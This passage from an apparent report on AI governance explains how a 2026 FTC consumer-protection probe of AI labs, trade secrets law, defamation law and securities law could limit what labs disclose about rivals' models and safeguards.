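The FTC investigation that officials confirmed on 30 September is about consumer protection. The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) says the agency is looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, and could formally demand information. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, distinguishes this investigation from the FTC's 2024 inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, which concerned competition.

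The FTC investigation could still reach labs' assessments of their rivals. If the FTC asks why a lab released a model, the answer may include a memo about a competitor. A lab that advertised the best safeguards in the industry would have trouble explaining an internal assessment that ranked a rival's higher. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, citing Reuters, reports that the FTC is also expected to examine METR. Labs may wonder whether what they show an evaluator could end up with the government.

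### Trade secrets, defamation and securities law

A lab can generally test a competitor's released model and publish the results, subject to any terms of use it has accepted. But under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the competitor can sue a lab that acquires or reveals its trade secrets when the lab knows, or should know, that someone obtained them improperly. For example, a new recruit might have taken a training schedule from the competitor. This gives the lab a legal reason to withhold some of its evidence even if it wants to publish its conclusion.

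Defamation law matters most for claims about safeguards. "Company B doesn't screen for bioweapons questions" is a statement of fact, and Company B could sue if it were false and harmed the company's reputation. In the United States, a prominent company would probably have to prove that the lab knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. In England, Company B would have to show serious financial loss, but the lab would then have to prove the statement true. A dated estimate with reasons, such as a 70% chance that a competitor will have a comparable model by June, is safer because it is clearly a judgment.

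Securities law restricts what a lab can tell investors about its position. American companies are liable for important false statements in the documents they use to sell new shares, even if the mistake was honest. The law gives many corporate forecasts some protection, but not those made in connection with an initial public offering. A prospectus that promised a year's lead over every competitor would be legally risky for a company like Anthropic. Investors could also sue over a half-truth if a lab told them it was far ahead while estimating in an internal memo that a rival was three months behind. Labs therefore have a legal reason to keep their claims to investors consistent with the assessments behind their safety decisions.
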